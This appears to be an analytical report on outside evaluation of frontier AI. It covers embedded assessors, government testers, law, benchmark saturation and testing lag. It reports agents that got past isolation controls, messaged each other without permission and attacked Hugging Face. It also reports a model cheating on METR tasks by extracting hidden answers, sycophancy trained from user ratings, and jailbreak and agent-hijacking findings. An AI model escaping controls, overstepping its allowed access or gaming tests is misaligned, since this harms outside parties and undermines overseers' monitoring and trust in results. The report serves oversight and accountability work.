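OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

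The lack of standards reasonably explains caution about publication, since an ordinary employee doesn't publish reports on the company's secrets. It explains limits on what assessors may see less well, because OpenAI already has rules about what its own safety researchers can read and whom they can ask. The November terms fall short of the September pledge but are much better than six days on site. They also leave out the basic task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessments will do.

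### What Anthropic has done on its own pledge

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

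METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

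METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report show how much the terms of outside review can differ. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions, but even an unused veto can influence reviewers because they know about it while writing.

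The second review, published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. The review therefore made public a disagreement on a question that matters to Anthropic's safety decisions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, a much broader right than the one it described in October, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

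Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. METR needs Anthropic's continued consent, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. These limits remove the most obvious financial conflicts, but evaluators still depend on developers for access.

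### Government testers

Britain and the United States established AI safety institutes in 2023 and in 2025 renamed them the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with similar organisations, including the EU, India and Singapore. CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models.

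These agreements can uncover flaws that the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's experts at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the full sequence succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Discovering this required expertise in both traditional cybersecurity and AI agents.

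A developer can also release a model before government testers have finished checking it. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI was unable to properly test that version, so it could not confirm whether the fix worked.

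Shakeel Hashim concludes in the article that government testing is of limited use if companies have no duty to act on it. This is true of release decisions, because neither institute can block a model under a voluntary agreement. But the ChatGPT Agent case shows that testing can still improve a product when the company wants to improve it. Both institutes' work with OpenAI has also focused on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about bad medical advice or emotional dependence.

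### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine developers, including for refusing a request, whereas an assessor inside OpenAI can only report a refusal. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

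New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties make it riskier to conceal an incident, but the reports still depend on what the company notices and how it classifies the event. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support that commitment, and they plausibly do. But the accord leaves each signatory to negotiate access and publication separately, so it is much easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-like access.

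Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No trial has yet tested that allegation. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, which none of the four assessors can read. But litigation is slow and usually starts after something has gone wrong.

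### What can an auditor certify without an accepted standard?

A financial auditor can certify that a company's accounts follow accounting rules because those rules exist. AI developers and regulators have no comparable standard for deciding that a model is safe. One auditor might test the medical chatbot with textbook questions and another with messages from real parents, and they could reach opposite conclusions even if both were careful and honest. If a law required only a certificate of safety, developers would have a reason to hire the auditor who used textbook questions.

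Better access does not solve this problem. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, admitted afterwards that they lacked good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents were doing and why. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

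Auditors can start by checking whether the developer followed its stated process and reported the results honestly, including whether it ran every test it described, reported the failures, set its limits in advance and investigated its alarms. These questions have factual answers even while researchers disagree about which test is best. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a related approach, in which evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. The approach borrows from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

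Some claims are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can partly check whether a model attempted subversion during internal use by inspecting records for gaps. It is harder to check whether strong tests would provoke subversion, because that depends on how good the tests are, and auditors have no accepted way to measure this. An honest auditor would state their confidence in each claim separately.

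Evaluators have started to adopt rules for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim a test was designed to examine and describe the set-up. Reviewers can also state what they did not check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed whether the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report was adequate, and said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold some of that evidence from readers.

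A process audit would have caught the developer that published one clean test out of ten. The auditor would ask for the records of every run and find the nine failures, without deciding which version of the test was best. But the same audit would pass the well-run company whose test questions always state the child's weight. The auditor should therefore certify only that the developer carried out and reported its tests honestly, not that the chatbot is safe.

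## Are the methods keeping pace with capabilities and deployment?

Even an honest, well-audited result goes out of date. If the medical chatbot's developer replaces the model a month after an audit, the auditor's certificate describes a product that nobody uses any more. Four periods are easier to measure than the often-mentioned lag of safety research behind AI capabilities: how long a test stays informative, how long a careful study takes, how long testers get before a release, and how long governments take to make rules.

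### From 5% to 98% in 14 months

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became saturated in 14 months.

When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in a run that Epoch began on 29 September, according to the results site LLM Reference.

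The last two scores come from a set that Epoch corrected in June 2026, so better questions could explain part of the rise, but not a large part. Even if all the faulty problems, 42% of FrontierMath, had been impossible, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% (5/58) of the sound problems. Leaked answers probably don't explain the earlier gains either. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those (25%) than on the 20 that Epoch withheld (55%).

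A test can look saturated under one set-up and not under another. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score to support its claim that the model saturates the test.

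Saturation matters for safety because developers used to treat low scores as evidence that a model was harmless. They reasoned that a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that this argument was becoming harder to make. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that it would fail over the next year. He was largely right about biology, since several developers could not rule out dangerous help from their 2025 models. When a model scores high, its developer has to show that its safeguards work, even though the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR considered tests of safeguards rudimentary at the time of the article.

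Testers can still write harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so there is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). The test leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it can't distinguish between weaker models that all score zero.

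Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a cybersecurity benchmark with four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. Yet it discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software while attempting the challenges, so a model can be dangerous long before it saturates a benchmark.

### A range that went from too hard to too easy

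AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation, never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

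The models took an easier test than the one AISI had planned. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no security team responding to the attack and that AISI had turned off some Windows protections. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or a human guide could improve them.

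Time and cost can still distinguish models when their success rates are the same. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had perfect success rates, but an attacker could make about five attempts with the newer model for the price of two with the older one.

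### When METR's scale ran out

METR wanted a measure with a clearer meaning than a benchmark score, so it used human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, and estimates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish in minutes.

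There is no highest possible horizon, but any set of tasks has a longest one. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

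| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

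In November METR updated the measure with much longer tasks. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of

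2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

in a year. To keep its tasks ahead of the models for another year, METR would need some that take a person ten working weeks. It would then have to pay several people to do each one, or estimate the time and accept a less certain scale.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such horizons greatly exaggerate what AI agents can do at work. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four. The company figures also don't come from a fixed test, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. Naam's criticism is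 a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as a week of office work, but it doesn't make the measurement problem any smaller, because a model that is unreliable at work can still become too capable for a test's tasks to measure its limits.

### Studies that describe last year's models

The trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 and found that mid-2025 models helped them little. Its results were published in February 2026. Between August 2025 and then, seven models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Much stronger models were therefore available by the time the results came out.

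Part of this delay is avoidable. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic ended on 29 October 2026 and came out a week later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A randomised trial takes longer to analyse and check, but researchers could publish the main result first. They could also add new models to a trial that is already running, as medical researchers sometimes do with new drugs. The time participants spend in the study is harder to cut, especially for harms that develop slowly, such as dependence.

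Reassuring findings about capability also go out of date sooner than alarming ones. If a trial shows that a model gives novices substantial help with a virus, a more capable model with the same safeguards will probably help at least as much. If the trial shows little help, the next model may still give more. Propensity can change in either direction between versions, so a study of how much one version flatters its users may be a poor guide to the next.

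### Four days in November

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, but customers couldn't read the results until AISI published them two weeks later, on 1 December. At the median run time of 15.4 hours, 12 runs in a row would take nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four. More computers can shorten an automated test in this way, but they can't shorten an eight-week trial with human participants.

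The public waited longer for the results on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, because AISI had lost testing time to a safety problem of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during an earlier cyber test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. The pause was sensible, but it shows that dangerous capabilities also slow testing.

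We can't tell from one four-day window how much time testers usually get, but AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 and the reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI also suggest that testing is rushed.

Evaluators don't have to work to the release schedule if they study a company continuously instead of one model at a time. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and examined results from unreleased models. OpenAI's embedded assessments could offer the same advantage, within the limits on the assessors' access. But if the developer keeps releasing models during a longer study, the public still won't get a warning before each launch.

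### Rules take years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models more than five years later, in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it. An international agreement may take longer. The Jakarta Post reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, but that would only begin the negotiations.

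Some of this delay is useful, because companies need notice and public consultation can expose a bad rule. The delay also does less damage if a law sets a general duty. A law drafted in July 2025 around FrontierMath Tier 4 scores would have been nearly useless by September 2026, but the AI Act's requirement for adversarial testing doesn't depend on any one benchmark.

Official advice can change much faster. Within days of AISI publishing the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued voluntary advice that organisations should reassess their defences and, according to Engadget, consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier out of date.

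### Twelve times as many users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. At a hypothetical rate of one user in a million each week, a failure would have harmed 100 people a week in 2023 and would harm 1,200 now, even if the chatbot had not changed.

To keep the number at 100, OpenAI would have to reduce the rate to one in 12 million. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have needed three million clean trials, each representing a typical user's week, to support the original limit, and would need 36 million to support the new one. Growth in use therefore makes the same test less adequate, even if capabilities don't advance.

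New users may also differ from the people in existing tests. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If growth shifts to those regions, more conversations will take place in languages and health systems that evaluators have studied very little.

### Are the methods improving?

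METR has become better at detecting misleading results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on GPT-5. In the first, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. In the second, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. METR added that much more work would be needed as models improved. A year later, it could give three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol only because it had noticed the model's cheating. A less careful evaluator might have published the 270-hour figure without qualification.

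METR found some reassurance in that episode. OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, which suggested that it would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR says it could become more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Developers are also putting more work into safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of the company's major research areas. The increase sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. However, working weeks measure effort, and OpenAI does not show that its tests improved by a similar amount.

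The best hope of closing the gap may be to have AI systems do some of the safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated researchers correcting alignment failures. This is a promising task for AI because an automated researcher can run the same test before and after each attempted correction. But if the test is poor, the researcher may find a way to pass it without correcting the failure.

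Designing a good test appears to be harder. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports similar results from OpenAI, whose agents succeed in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 29% of attempts at building environments for training and evaluation. These rates may improve quickly. On research tasks that take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

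Automation also speeds up the development of the models that need testing. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to three times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If progress doubles in speed, a test that would have lasted 14 months will last about seven. To keep up, automated safety research would have to at least double the speed of test production, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much it speeds up that work.

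### Comparing things that have no common scale

We can't conclude from these figures that capabilities are advancing, say, three times as fast as evaluation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that such claims need an interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. The rise from 38% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 covers more percentage points than the rise from 5% to 38%, but it may not have required a greater advance in mathematics. Similarly, going from one hour to two on METR's measure may be easier or harder than going from 20 to 40.

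The maturity of a method has no natural unit either. A company that scores 4 on a maturity questionnaire isn't twice as mature as one that scores 2. A chart showing capability and maturity as two rising lines could make the gap between them look wide or narrow, depending on how its author scaled the axes.

This objection doesn't apply to comparisons of time, because a month is equally long for a tester and a developer. For example, AISI took five months to build a range that a model solved on first use, and one trial's results appeared after developers had released stronger models. We can also check whether the best models still get different scores on a test. On these comparisons, automated tests come closest to keeping up, while long studies of people and new laws are clearly too slow for the current pace of releases.

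Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Progress in cyberattacks during 2026 outran AISI's predictions even though the institute kept raising them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Naam, however, found that the original "AI 2027" scenario overestimated the length of tasks that agents can complete at work by a factor of more than 100. These findings are compatible because AISI and METR measured performance on well-defined tasks, while Naam looked at everyday research. Models will probably solve next year's cyber ranges sooner than seems likely today, but they may not be equally good at messier work.

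## How does release before harms are understood create risk?

If developers release systems faster than testers can study them, users will be the first to encounter some of the faults. The amount of harm then depends on how many people use the system and how long the developer takes to fix the faults.

### Exposure, failure rate and time to fix

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

harm before correction = exposure × failure rate × time to fix.

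Suppose people have ten million conversations a week with the medical chatbot about doses, 0.1% of its answers are dangerous, and the developer takes six weeks to correct the fault (all invented figures). The result is

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 6 = 60,000 dangerous answers.

Fewer than 60,000 people would be injured, because some would check the label. But even a rare failure happens often when a system gives enough answers. A tester who reads 1,000 answers would expect to see one dangerous answer, while the public would receive 10,000 dangerous answers every week.

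The time to fix a fault is the time needed to notice it, decide to act, and have engineers change the system. A company with excellent engineers can still be slow if nobody is looking for faults or nobody has the authority to act on them.

The model treats all failures alike, so it works best for frequent harms of similar severity. It is of little use for assessing the risk from a single answer that helps someone build a weapon.

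### Harm that builds up unseen

Some harms take so long to appear that a product can reach millions of people first. Imagine a companion app that gains 100,000 new users a week. One user in 100 will become dependent on it, but only after six months. By the time the first cases appear,

100,000 × 26 = 2.6 million

people have started using the app, and 26,000 of them will become dependent unless something changes. The developer could respond on the very day it sees the first case and still face a large problem.

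The early data would also look reassuring. Frequent use in the first months could mean that people enjoy the app or that they are starting to depend on it, and a chart of daily users looks the same either way.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. This lets outside researchers study the model closely and small companies adapt it, but the developer can't delete downloaded copies.

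In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. A Marketing AI Institute commentary points out that OpenAI could not have rolled it back if it had been an open model. Many users would probably have moved to a corrected version, but a fraudster who preferred the faulty one would have had no reason to switch.

Theft of a model's weights can have the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

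### Collingridge's dilemma

Users can find a product hard to give up even when it is technically easy to withdraw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and organisations rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge when they argue for finding risks before deployment.

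Suppose a clinic lets the medical chatbot answer its night-time calls and, over the next year, lays off the nurses who used to answer them. The clinic then learns that the chatbot sometimes underestimates emergencies. If it switches the chatbot off, nobody will answer the phone that night, so it may reasonably keep a system it would not have installed had it known about the fault.

Emotional dependence makes the dilemma worse, because the people a chatbot harms most may also suffer most when it disappears. OpenAI faced some of this difficulty in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

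### One flaw in many products

Developers sell other companies access to their models, and those companies build their own products with them. If the model behind a medical chatbot mixes up two units of measurement, the same error may appear in a pharmacy's app, a nursery's assistant and a translation service that use that model.

Two apps that use the same model may make the same mistake, so the second app is less useful as a second opinion. A parent who checks one app against the other may have no way of knowing that the same model produced both answers.

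Faults also take longer to correct. The developer can update its own chatbot, but the pharmacy may have kept its app on an older version of the model to avoid unexpected changes, and each company has to learn that the fault affects it. But a shared model also lets one repair reach many products, if they all accept the update.

### Who pays for the mistake?

A company has weaker reasons to prevent harm when someone else bears the cost. Suppose an early release would earn a developer $10 million and cause $30 million of damage, of which the developer would pay $2 million in refunds and legal settlements. The developer would gain $8 million, while society as a whole, including the developer, would lose $20 million. An accurate risk estimate would not by itself change the developer's decision, because the release would still be profitable.

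A system may harm people and companies that never chose to use it, such as a person whose photograph a stranger alters or a company whose computers an AI agent enters, and they can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription.

### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

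OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The company uses several scores to decide which responses to reward during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This score could reward flattery because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. It also weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI made other changes, including to how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes the combination may have caused the sycophancy.

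Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update showed no serious problem, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update.

The user trial was unlikely to detect the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring their approval, so a model that won approval through flattery would do well in both. A trial with more users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have made the flattery easier to detect.

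A direct test would probably have detected the sycophancy. OpenAI could have written 200 messages in which someone proposes a bad idea, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without telling the doctor, and compared how often the old and new versions encouraged it. If the share rose from 5% to 25% (invented figures), or from 10 messages to 50, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The company already had research projects on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. The tests that could block a release focused on malicious users.

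OpenAI acted quickly once the update was out. It completed the rollout by Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people were harmed, and counting them would be difficult because someone who quit a job on bad advice might never have blamed the chatbot.

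OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even without precise measurements. It also added tests for sycophancy. These changes address this mistake, but the next model may again have a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### Grok: a harm that was already well known

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the pictures in public replies. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, and later said it had blocked such edits to pictures of real people.

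Developers did not need a public release to discover that image generators can make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues describe this use of AI as well documented, although researchers lack good data on how common it is. xAI could also have tested for it easily by photographing a few dozen consenting adults, prompting Grok in plain language to undress them, and counting how often it produced the images. It is unclear whether xAI ran a test like this. It may have skipped testing, or tested and decided to accept the result.

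Measures of user satisfaction would have been as misleading here as they were for GPT-4o, because the person who asked for the picture got what he wanted. A company can switch off an image tool in minutes, but it can't retrieve pictures that people have already saved.

### Hugging Face: harm before any release

The model mainly responsible for breaking into Hugging Face was not available to the public in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing it internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents running on this model, and some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test tasks.

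A separate investigation by METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
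| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity had made an internal service fail |
| 8 July | OpenAI resumed testing after repairs, and agents rebuilt the message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face |

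The decision on 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's own account. The people handling the incident on 5 July did not know that colleagues had seen the message board in May. About eight weeks passed between that sighting and the discovery of the breach. The company already had some of the evidence, so most of the delay was in recognising how serious the behaviour was.

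The test encouraged the behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, so they continued the attack for no gain in score. Before the test, OpenAI could have checked whether the tasks were solvable and rewarded agents for saying that they were stuck.

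OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure during the same test. A capability test without safeguards can therefore overstate the danger to customers and also endanger people outside the company.

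The main missing check was monitoring. OpenAI already used AI systems to read the written reasoning of many of its models during training, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The older monitors would probably have given less warning, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident with the benefit of hindsight. The same review found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission during an earlier training run, so searching the training records might have given a much longer warning.

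### What can be said for learning from release?

Some harms appear only once a product is in use. A year before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI saw fewer people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A tester in 2024 could have imagined such conversations but not known how common they would become. Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was also discovered only once the vaccines were in use.

Delay can also hurt people. Suppose that, without a chatbot, some parents guess a dose and get it badly wrong, and that the medical chatbot would prevent 40 of these overdoses a month. It would also cause some of its own, either five a month or 100, and the developer doesn't yet know which. If the number is five, a six-month delay forgoes a net benefit of

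(40 − 5) × 6 = 210 fewer overdoses.

If the number is 100, releasing the chatbot for six months causes a net

(100 − 40) × 6 = 360 additional overdoses.

If the only choices were full release and a six-month delay, release would be better whenever the developer was more than about 63% sure that the lower number was right.

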